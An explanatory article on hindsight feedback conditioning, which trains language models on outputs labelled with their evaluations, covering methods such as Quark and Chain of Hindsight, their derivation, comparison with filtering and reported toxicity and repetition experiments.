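# Hindsight feedback conditioning for language model training

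## What does it mean to train on outputs labelled with their evaluation?

Hindsight feedback conditioning trains a language model on good and bad outputs together. A person or a program judges each output, and the developer places that judgement before the output in the training text. The model learns what kind of output tends to follow a favourable or an unfavourable judgement. To get a good output later, the user includes the favourable judgement with the request. The method is called "hindsight" because the judgement is made after the output, even though it comes first in the training text.

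Most forms of the method date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers wanted something simpler than reinforcement learning and worked with models that are weak by present standards. A version that uses free-form written critiques followed in 2025. An even simpler alternative to all of these is to discard the bad outputs and train only on the rest. The method is therefore worth using only if bad outputs, labelled as bad, teach the model something that the good outputs don't.

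### Training with and without a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, so that for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise this sum over a very large body of text. The objective is the same for true and false sentences. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things a model imitates as a result.

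Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt $x$ with an output $y$ that the developer wants reproduced. It raises $\log p(y \mid x)$, so its results can be only as good as the outputs in the set. Developers can therefore filter the set by having a judge score the outputs and training only on those above some threshold. Korbak and colleagues write this as the ordinary loss, set to zero for every document whose average score is too low. When the outputs are the model's own, filtering them this way is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For example, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and the correct solutions become the training set.

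Reinforcement learning also learns from bad outputs, using a numerical reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples outputs from the current model, then makes each one more probable if its reward exceeds a second trained network's prediction and less probable if it falls short. It also clips each update to limit how far a single step can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and scales the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) count GRPO among the strongest methods that train on fresh samples, especially in mathematics, where a program can usually check the answer.

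Both algorithms commonly carry a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the model near a reference model $p_0$, usually the one that training started from. In the form that Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, give for PPO, the algorithm maximizes a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r = r - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

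where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has made some output ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The output then loses about 0.23 of its reward. Without such a charge the model can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly.

### The recipe

Hindsight feedback conditioning keeps the loss of supervised fine-tuning and, like reinforcement learning, keeps the bad outputs. It has four steps.

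1. Collect outputs. They can come from the model in training, from other models or from documents that people wrote.
2. Judge them. Lu and colleagues used a commercial toxicity scorer; Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, checked final answers against the known solution; Luo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-nano, write short reviews.
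3. Put the judgement before the output. Whatever text or token does this job is the feedback label.
4. Train on all the outputs with the ordinary next-token loss. This is conditional training.

At use, the favourable label goes in front of the new prompt, and the model continues from there.

The order in step 3 matters because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Putting the judgement first teaches the model to produce an output that matches it, whereas putting it after the output would teach the model to criticize outputs, which is a different technique (critique fine-tuning). Luo and colleagues describe the label as a dependent variable in training, where it is determined by the judge's evaluation of the output, and as an independent variable at use, where the user chooses it freely.

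Filtering raises $\log p(y \mid x)$ over only the good outputs, while conditional training raises $\log p(y \mid c, x)$ over all of them, where $c$ is the label. If a model solves 10 problems out of 100, filtering leaves 10 training examples, while conditional training keeps all 100, 90 of them with a bad label. In its basic form, the loss has no term that penalizes a bad answer. Training also makes bad answers more probable given the bad label, and the hope is that this does not make them more probable given the good label. Ideally, a model given the good label reproduces the outputs that received it, in the proportions in which they occurred.

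### One question in four formats

A good answer to the question "How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05?" splits the interval at the full hour and gets 85 minutes. A bad answer subtracts 1440 from 1605, as though an hour had 100 minutes, and gets 165. The table shows how each of four methods would use this pair of answers. Italicized words stand for special tokens that the developer adds to the model's vocabulary.

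| Format | Training text with the good answer | Training text with the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward token | *token for the highest reward* How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 20 minutes to 15:00, then 65 more: 85 minutes. | *token for the lowest reward* How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 1605 − 1440 = 165, so 165 minutes. |
| Good/bad pair in one sequence | How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? Bad: 1605 − 1440 = 165, so 165 minutes. Good: 20 minutes to 15:00, then 65 more: 85 minutes. | The same text holds both answers. |
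| Rewritten instruction | Generate a correct answer to this problem. How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 20 minutes to 15:00, then 65 more: 85 minutes. | Generate a wrong answer to this problem. How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 1605 − 1440 = 165, so 165 minutes. |
| Written critique | *opening marker* Correct and clear; splits the interval at the full hour. *closing marker* How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 20 minutes to 15:00, then 65 more: 85 minutes. | *opening marker* Wrong: treats clock times as ordinary numbers. *closing marker* How long is it from 14:40 to 16:05? 1605 − 1440 = 165, so 165 minutes. |

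Quark, a method developed by Lu and colleagues, labels outputs with reward tokens. It sorts the outputs collected so far by reward, divides the sorted list into equal parts (five in the toxicity experiments) and gives each part its own token, so the token records where an output ranks among the others. The model learns what a new token means only from the outputs that follow it.

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a bad answer and a good one in the same training sequence, each labelled with its evaluation. The bad answer comes first, so the model can use the difference between the two when it predicts the good one. The labels "bad" and "good" are ordinary English words that the model knows from pretraining. Liu and colleagues exclude them from the loss because they argue that training the model to predict them would hinder generation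 when the model is used.

Zhang and colleagues write the judgement as an instruction. Each problem initially comes with an instruction to answer correctly. If the model's answer is wrong, a script changes the instruction to ask for a wrong answer and leaves the answer itself unchanged, so the example now shows an instruction being followed. This is called hindsight relabelling. Luo and colleagues use written critiques, which can identify the specific mistake. A model trained on outputs labelled this way is called a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). Given a piece of written feedback, it produces an output that would have received that feedback.

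### Where the idea came from

Training language models on labelled text is older than any of these methods. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a recurrent network, the standard language model of the time, on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. They labelled each sentence with six properties, including its length, its theme, whether a professional critic wrote it and whether the reviewer liked the film. The network received these labels as an extra input at every word, and users could set them freely when generating text. Adding the labels lowered the network's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 24.4 to 23.3.

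Ficler and Goldberg also made an early comparison between training with labels and filtering. For several combinations of properties, they trained separate networks, without labels, on only the matching sentences. The separate networks did better when the combination had few properties and many sentences matched. As they added properties, fewer sentences matched, and the single network trained on all the sentences with labels did better. This result concerns style, and an output can match a style without being good, but the same trade-off between clean data and plentiful data appears in every later comparison.

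Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) scaled the idea up to 1.6 billion parameters in *CTRL* and named the labels control codes, a term still in use. Each training text begins with a code. Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation gives Links, Books and Wikipedia as examples, so most codes indicate where a text came from. Some came closer to an evaluation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) combined CTRL's Reviews code with a high or low rating to generate positive or negative passages. But the rating in a review grades the film or product under review, whereas a feedback label grades the text itself.

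The other source of the method is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses an action given both the state of the world and a goal, whereas an ordinary policy is given only the state. Early in training, the learner rarely reaches its goal and so rarely earns a reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses this by changing the goal after the fact. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, its movements are still a good example of how to reach that spot. Zhang and colleagues apply the scheme to language by treating the instruction as the goal, the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

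The goal can also be a score. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, gives the policy a target return (the total reward of an episode) as an input and trains it by supervised learning on past episodes and the returns they achieved. The Decision Transformer of Lili Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this into next-token prediction. A sequence model trains on recorded episodes with the return written before the actions, and when used, it is given a high return and generates the actions. Return-conditioned learning is known to fail in some cases, for instance when a high return was due more to luck than to the actions. Lu and colleagues name the Decision Transformer, control codes and the KL penalty of PPO as their three sources. They simplify the setting by treating a whole output as a single action with a single reward.

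### The choices that separate the methods

| Method | Feedback label | Judged outputs in one training text | Data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark (Lu and colleagues) | Reward token | One | Online | Fine-tuning |
| Chain of Hindsight (Liu and colleagues) | Short phrase from a template | Two or more | Offline | Fine-tuning |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (Zhang and colleagues) | Instruction | One | Online | Fine-tuning |
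| Conditional pretraining (Korbak and colleagues) | Good or bad token | One document, with a label for each sentence or line | Offline | Pretraining |
| Feedback-conditional policy (Luo and colleagues) | Free-form critique | One | Offline, then online | Fine-tuning |

The form of the label determines how much of the judgement it preserves. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods that train on verbal feedback by how much they compress it, from conditioning on whole critiques to reducing the feedback to a single number. In the clock example, a reward token marks the answer of 165 minutes as poor, while the critique also explains why. But critiques vary in wording, so the model has to infer which ones are favourable.

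Liu and colleagues regard the methods of Zhang and of Korbak as chains of length one, with a single output in the context. This description is slightly loose for Korbak's method, where a document contains many labels, but they apply to successive parts of one text rather than to competing answers. Longer chains let the model compare answers, but they require more computation, and the model may copy the earlier answer when the two are similar. Liu and colleagues discourage this copying by hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

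Offline training uses a fixed set of judged outputs, while online training keeps sampling from the current model and judging the new outputs. Quark conditions sampling on the highest reward token, so if the method works, the pool of outputs improves each round. Luo and colleagues similarly condition sampling on a favourable critique, but then obtain a new critique of each output and train on the output with that critique, so an output that falls short of the favourable critique gets a more accurate label.

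The last choice is when to start using labels. Korbak and colleagues add them during pretraining, with a small model trained from scratch. Large models are slow to forget what they have learned, so it seemed better to label unwanted behaviour from the start. The other methods begin with a pretrained model, which requires far fewer judgements and can already interpret labels written in plain words.

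## What does the model learn when it is conditioned on "good"?

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, a model conditioned on "good" learns to give the same outputs as before, but it gives each one more or less often depending on how likely the judge is to approve it. Filtering produces the same model. One method may still work better in practice, where data is limited and the model fits it imperfectly.

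### The target

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base distribution, meaning the probability that the source of the training outputs answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, before any feedback. A judge then labels the output. Judges can be inconsistent, so the judge's approval is also a probability, $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of outputs among those with the good label:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

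The denominator is the overall chance of a good output for this prompt. It is the same for every $y$, so the target is proportional to $p(y \mid x)$ times $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. An output gains probability if its chance of approval is above the prompt's average and loses it if below.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for policies conditioned on a return, with actions in place of outputs. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats alignment in general as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

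To see that conditional training reaches this target, take only the examples labelled good. Their outputs follow $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$, so the average loss of a model $\pi$ on them is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \log \pi(y \mid \text{good}, x) = H + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \text{good}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{good}, x)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the target, which training can't change. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the target.

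A language model writes one token at a time, and the judge sees only the finished output. Applying Bayes' rule to the next token $y_t$ shows what the model has to learn:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \text{good}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction compares the chance of eventual approval after the token with the chance before it. In the clock problem from the previous section, suppose that 30% of all answers are right, but only 5% of those that begin with "1605" are. Conditioning on "good" then makes that opening one sixth as probable. The model therefore has to forecast the verdict implicitly at every token. Luo and colleagues say this is why training is needed. The feedback comes only after the whole response, so nobody can sample from the target directly.

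### Filtering has the same target

Filtering keeps the same outputs that conditional training labels good, so they follow $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$. By the same argument, the filtered model's loss is lowest when its $\pi(y \mid x)$ equals $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$. In the ideal case, the bad outputs affect only how a conditional model responds to the bad label.

*RL's Razor* (2025) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, sampling from a distribution and keeping only the successes yields that distribution conditioned on success.

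The equivalence also covers reward tokens. With $K$ equal buckets, every output above the highest cut-off gets the top token, and no output below it does, so the target for that token is the base distribution restricted to the top $1/K$ of outputs. Filtering with the same cut-off gives the same distribution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues obtain this result for imitation of the best episodes. Their formula for keeping the top fraction is the same as the one for return conditioning, except that "return above the threshold" replaces "return equal to the requested value".

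Quark differs from this in two details. Lu and colleagues sort the outputs for all prompts together, so a prompt that tends to elicit toxic text may have far fewer than $1/K$ of its outputs in the top bucket. They also add a KL penalty, which moves the optimum part of the way back towards the original model.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, with base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The judge approves them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 samples. The last two columns give the target after one round of training and after a second, in which the developer trains only on fresh samples from the new model.

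| Answer | Samples | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 450 | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| B | 300 | 120 | 180 | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| C | 150 | 120 | 30 | 35.8% | 50.7% |
| D | 50 | 45 | 5 | 13.4% | 21.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 335 | 665 | | |

Before training, the chance of a good answer is 0.335. Filtering keeps 335 samples, 50 of which are answer A, so a model fitted to them gives A with probability 50/335, or 14.9%. A model trained conditionally learns the same probabilities for the "good" label, because the same 335 samples follow that label in its training data. Multiplying each answer's probability by its chance of approval and adding the results gives the new chance of a good answer, which is about 0.57 after the first round and about 0.70 after the second.

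Answer A still makes up 15% of outputs after the first round, although the judge rejects it nine times out of ten. A was so common in the base distribution that even the small fraction the judge approves supplies many of the good examples. A model asked for a good output therefore doesn't always give the best one, which here is D.

A single round can make an answer at most $1/p(\text{good} \mid x)$ times as probable, because the ratio of the target to the base distribution is $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)/p(\text{good} \mid x)$ and the numerator can't exceed 1. In the example this cap is 2.99, and D, the answer most likely to be approved, becomes 2.69 times as probable. The cap is also the average number of samples needed to get one good output. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the general condition that rejection sampling can produce a target distribution only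 if the ratio of target to proposal has an upper bound.

The cap matters most for rare answers. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and finds an elegant solution once in a million attempts, one ideal round raises that second rate to at most one in 100,000. A solution that the base distribution never produces still has zero probability after the round.

How often each label occurs doesn't change the optimum for a fully flexible model, because the total loss is a weighted sum with one term per label and the model can minimize each term separately. Luo and colleagues make this point for written feedback. A developer can therefore train on equal numbers of good and bad examples without changing the optimal behavior under either label. Dropping outputs for a reason other than their label, such as their length, does change the target, because it changes the base distribution. The weights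 also matter if the model can't fit every label well, because training then favours the labels it sees most.

### The same target as a reward problem

The target is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. For any feedback $c$ and any distribution $\pi$ over outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log p(c \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \log p(c \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

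This follows from taking logarithms in Bayes' rule, subtracting $\log \pi(y)$ and averaging over $\pi$. The left side is a reward with a KL penalty of strength 1, where the reward is the log-probability that output $y$ would receive feedback $c$. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi$ is the target. Luo and colleagues give this result for the feedback-conditional policy.

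In the four-answer example, the target scores $\log 0.335$, or about −1.09. The untrained model has no penalty, but its average reward is −1.46, so it scores lower. A model that always gave answer D would have a reward of −0.11 and a penalty of 3.00 for never giving the other answers, for a total of about −3.11. Conditioning on "good" is thus a fairly cautious form of optimization.

In the special case of error-free yes/no labels, the reward is zero for every correct output and minus infinity for every wrong one, which rules out wrong outputs. Luo and colleagues note that the target also maximizes the 0–1 reward without a penalty, but so does every other distribution over correct outputs, including one that always gives the same correct answer.

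Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the target the filtered model and shows that, of all the distributions that never produce a wrong output, it is the closest to the base distribution in KL divergence. It preserves the proportions among correct outputs, so if one correct proof was three times as probable as another, it still is. Reinforcement learning with a 0–1 reward and a KL penalty approaches this distribution as the penalty's strength falls to zero, if the model can represent it.

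### Why the training uses maximum likelihood

The target solves a reward problem, but developers usually can't optimize that reward directly because they can't compute it. The reward is the logarithm of $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability that a person would write exactly the feedback $c$. A person who writes "correct, but long-winded" supplies one sample from this distribution, but nobody knows how likely that person was to write those exact words.

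Luo and colleagues therefore reverse the direction of the KL divergence. Optimizing the reward minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{target})$, which averages over the model's own outputs. They minimize the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over outputs from the target. Taken over all feedback in proportion to how often it occurs, the forward KL becomes

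$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)\Big] = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)} \big[\log \pi(y \mid c, x)\big].$$

The right side requires only samples of outputs paired with the feedback each one received, which is what the training set contains. Minimizing the right side is the same as conditional training. Because it averages over all feedback, the developer also doesn't have to decide in advance which critiques count as favourable.

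Dymetman gives another reason, which applies even when a program can check the answers. A standard language model assigns nonzero probability to every output, including wrong ones, while the filtered model assigns wrong outputs zero probability. The reverse KL from any such language model to the filtered model is therefore infinite and can't be used to rank these models. The forward KL avoids this problem because it averages only over correct outputs.

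Both KL directions have the same optimum, but they lead to different errors when the model can't reach it. Dymetman's toy example has five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model gives valid outputs 93% of the time and in the right proportions. Another gives them 98% of the time, but a single output makes up 88% of its total. The second candidate scores better on the penalized reward here when the penalty strength is below about 0.06. The first does better on forward KL, at 0.07 against 0.91, where lower is better. Maximum likelihood thus keeps more of the variety among good outputs but lets through more bad ones. Dymetman argues that the opposite tendency helps explain why models trained with verifiable rewards lose diversity, though his demonstration is a toy experiment.

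### Repeated rounds

In a second round, the developer samples under the good label, has the judge label the new outputs and fits the model to these alone. The first target is now the base distribution, so Bayes' rule multiplies by the chance of approval again. After $n$ such rounds, the target is proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^n.$$

This is also the solution to the reward problem above with a penalty of strength $1/n$, so each round lets the model move further from the original. In each round, the chance of a good answer rises by the variance of $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ across the current outputs, divided by its mean. In the example, the first round adds 0.077/0.335, or 0.23. Later gains are smaller, and a third round raises the chance only from 0.70 to 0.77.

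Reweighting by reward and refitting is an established reinforcement learning algorithm called reward-weighted regression. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) that each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and then rescales. If the reward is the judge's verdict on a single output, this is the update above. They prove that the expected return never falls between rounds, that it rises wherever the available actions differ in value, and that the policy converges to the optimum. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that the policy can fit each round's result exactly, which no real language model can do.

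Convergence isn't always desirable. In the example, the judge approves D 90% of the time and C 80% of the time, so D overtakes C in the tenth round and eventually becomes the only answer. If that small preference is a quirk of the judge, such as a taste for longer answers, repeated rounds turn the quirk into the model's entire behaviour. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for generative models that retrain on selections of their own samples. Their expected reward rises to its maximum, while the variance of the reward collapses.

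If the yes/no labels are error-free, a second ideal round doesn't change the model. Every output of the first round's target is correct, so the judge approves all the new samples, and refitting on them gives the same model. Later rounds on such tasks can help only to the extent that real training falls short of the ideal, for instance if the model still makes mistakes when conditioned on "good".

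Ranking avoids this standstill because the cut-off rises as the outputs improve. If no scores are tied, keeping the top fifth of fresh samples in each of two rounds leaves the top 4% of the original base distribution. Quark progresses more slowly because Lu and colleagues keep the older samples in the pool. The four-answer example also slows down if the second round uses equal numbers of first-round and new samples, with the chance of a good answer reaching about 0.65 instead of 0.70.

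### Where an advantage over filtering could come from

Repeated rounds give conditional training an advantage over filtering only if the developer filters just once. The developer can also repeat filtering on fresh samples, and in the ideal case it has the same target as conditional training in each round. Other possible advantages of conditional training depend on the limits of real data and models.

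One such limit is the amount of data, since filtering keeps only 335 of the 1,000 samples in the example. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find this difference in their error bounds, where a learner that imitates the top fraction of episodes learns only from those, while a return-conditioned learner can use every episode. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) had earlier made the stronger claim that any experience can serve as optimal supervision once the policy is conditioned on its quality.

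However, bad samples improve the estimate for the good label only if the model uses some of the same parameters for both labels. A model that stores a separate table of probabilities for each label would estimate the probability of answer A under the good label as 50/335, with or without the 665 bad samples. Using all 1,000 samples to estimate how common A is (500/1,000) and how often the judge approves it (50/500) doesn't help either, because multiplying the two and dividing by the share of samples labeled good (335/1,000) gives 50/335 again.

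Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, analyse such sharing. They compare one labelled model trained on $K$ sources with $K$ separate models, each trained on its own source. The ratio of the two error bounds is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta_{\text{sim}}},$$

where $\beta_{\text{sim}}$ measures how much the sources have in common, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If good and bad outputs are the two sources and $\beta_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.9, the bound for the labelled model is about 26% lower. With nothing in common, the ratio is 1 and labelling gains nothing. The result assumes that the model can represent the true distributions, and it compares upper bounds on the average error over all sources, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement for the good label in particular.

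The gain from joint training can be larger for a rare label. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with Gaussian distributions whose means share some coordinates. If good and bad examples share 90% of these coordinates and only 10% of the examples are good, a model trained on the good examples alone must learn every coordinate from 10% of the data. A joint model learns the shared coordinates from all the data, which reduces the expected squared error for the good label by about four fifths.

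This comparison overstates the value of bad outputs when they come from the model itself. Good and bad outputs share mostly grammar, facts and the general form of an answer, which a pretrained model already has before either kind of training begins. It still has to learn which outputs the judge approves. Bad outputs help with this because they show directly what the judge rejects. With filtering, the model has to learn the difference from the good outputs and its own starting point. Experiments are needed to determine how much the direct contrast helps.

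Sharing parameters also has a drawback, because a conditional model has to represent both good and bad behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the larger model class this requires may cancel some of the benefit. Results from simulated robot control are mixed. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), plain return conditioning scores lower on average than filtered imitation on all three groups of datasets, while a modified version scores higher on two.

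The remaining possibility is a richer label. The equivalence with filtering holds separately for each label, so a model with five reward tokens matches five filtered models, one per bucket, and users can choose among them after training. A label can also be a written critique, which may occur only once in the training set. Filtering on its exact wording would leave a single example, but a conditional model can still learn from it if similar critiques have similar effects, which again depends on shared parameters. The derivation doesn't cover critiques that never occur in training, because the loss doesn't constrain the model's response to them. Whether the model responds sensibly depends on what it learned about such words in pretraining.

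## How do reward tokens work?

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning), by Lu and colleagues, alternates between sampling from a model and training it on those samples, labelled with reward tokens. Later methods also train on labelled outputs of every quality, but replace the reward token with other labels, such as a list of grades or the name of the output's source.

### The algorithm

Quark needs a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a function that scores outputs. It leaves $p_0$ unchanged and trains a copy, $p_\theta$. First, $p_0$ generates outputs for every prompt, and the scored outputs form a data pool. Each round then has four steps.

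1. Sample. The current model answers the prompts with the highest reward token, $r_K$, in front of them.
2. Score. The scoring function rates the new outputs, which join the pool.
3. Sort. The algorithm ranks the whole pool, old and new outputs together, and cuts the ranking into $K$ buckets of equal size. Each output gets the token of its bucket, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
4. Train. The model trains on outputs from every bucket, each with its token in front.

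After the last round, the user puts $r_K$ in front of a new prompt.

An output's token can change because the algorithm sorts the pool again in every round. Suppose the pool holds ten outputs with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. With five buckets, the outputs scoring 0.9 and 1.0 get the top token. If the next round adds ten outputs and eight of them score between 0.91 and 0.99, the output with 0.9 drops to the third bucket. As the pool improves, each token comes to represent higher scores. In the toxicity experiments, the text in every bucket became less toxic as training went on.

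The training step maximizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\; \underset{(x,y)\in B_k}{\mathrm{mean}} \Big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) - \beta\, P_k(x,y) \Big],$$

where $B_k$ is the bucket with token $r_k$ and

$$P_k(x,y) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r_k, x, y_{<t})\big).$$

To weight every bucket equally, the algorithm picks each training example by choosing a bucket uniformly at random, then picking an output $y$ with its prompt $x$ from that bucket. The first term in the brackets is ordinary conditional training.

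The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ again sets its strength. At each position $t$ in the output, it compares the original model's probabilities for the next token with those of the model in training. The original model is not given the reward token. The penalty applies to all the buckets, so it keeps the model near the original even when the reward token is one for bad text.

Lu and colleagues compute the KL penalty exactly, over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the trained model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 0.09. A common shortcut uses only the token that actually comes next, and gives −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, depending on the token. PPO subtracts an estimate of this kind from the reward, whereas Quark's penalty is part of the loss, so training can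 reduce it directly.

Quark also has no counterpart to PPO's second network. Ranking takes its place, which makes training simpler.

### Toxicity

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2-large, a model from 2019 with fewer than a billion parameters. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. They used Google's Perspective API for the score and set $K$ to 5. They trained on 85,000 prompts for 8,000 steps, which took about 100 GPU hours.

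In the test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The main measure is the toxicity of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Fluency is measured by the perplexity of the outputs under a larger GPT-2 model, where a low value indicates fluent text. The last column gives the toxicity result for prompts from a creative writing dataset that was not used in training.

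| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.442 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.343 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.234 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.193 |

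DExperts leaves GPT-2 unchanged and adjusts its probabilities during generation with two helper models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. It cuts GPT-2's toxicity by more than half on some measures, but its text is much less fluent. Quark and PPO reduce toxicity further and keep perplexity close to GPT-2's.

The difference between Quark and PPO is less certain. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs with different random seeds, and they measured toxicity with the same program that had supplied the reward. They therefore also asked people to compare pairs of outputs. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, raters found Quark's output less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On the story prompts, Quark led by 15% to 8%. Raters preferred Quark more clearly for fluency, by 28% to 18% on RealToxicityPrompts and 32% to 20% on the story prompts.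 So Quark matched PPO, a strong reinforcement learning baseline, on toxicity and probably wrote somewhat better text.

### Sentiment and repetition

In a second experiment, the model had to continue a text in the opposite mood, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Given negative openings, GPT-2 almost never wrote a positive continuation, while PPO did so 43.1% of the time and Quark 46.6%. CTRL, an earlier model that conditions on control codes but never trains on scored samples of its own, reached 18.9%. In the reverse task, where the model had to turn positive openings negative, 27.5% of Quark's continuations remained positive, compared with 32.2% for PPO and 99.1% for GPT-2.

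The third experiment concerned repetition, which is common when a small model always picks the most probable next token. For example, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia continued an officer's biography by promoting him to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. As the reward, Lu and colleagues used a diversity score, calculated by multiplying the shares of distinct word pairs, triples and quadruples in the text. If these shares are 80%, 90% and 95%, the score is 0.68.

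The main comparison here was with unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model gives probability to an unwanted token, such as one that would repeat earlier text. The plain fine-tuned model had a diversity score of 0.04, and human raters gave it 1.96 out of five for overall quality. Quark scored 0.35 for diversity and 2.77 for quality, unlikelihood training scored 0.61 and 3.00, and the two together scored 0.67 and 3.87. The raters gave passages from Wikipedia 4.07 for quality.

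Lu and colleagues were not surprised that unlikelihood training did better than reward tokens when each was used alone, because its loss penalizes repetition directly. A reward token scores the whole passage, so the model has to learn which words were responsible. When a developer can identify the bad tokens, penalizing them is evidently more effective than labelling the text that contains them. But few qualities are as easy to locate as repetition, and the large gain from combining the methods suggests that scoring the whole text added something that penalizing single tokens missed.

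### Which parts of Quark matter

Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing or changing parts of the algorithm on the toxicity task, using a separate set of validation prompts. The source of new samples made the largest difference. Average maximum toxicity was 0.194 when new samples were generated with the highest reward token in front of the prompts, 0.286 with a random token, and 0.291 when the samples came from the original GPT-2. In the last case the pool never improves, so the top token only represents the best fifth of what GPT-2 writes. Training on GPT-2's samples still accounts for most of the fall from its original level of about 0.53, and sampling from the improving model accounts for the rest.

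More frequent sampling also lowered toxicity for the same number of training steps and made the outputs more varied. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool initially reduces overfitting, and that fluency later declines as the model is optimized more strongly for the reward.

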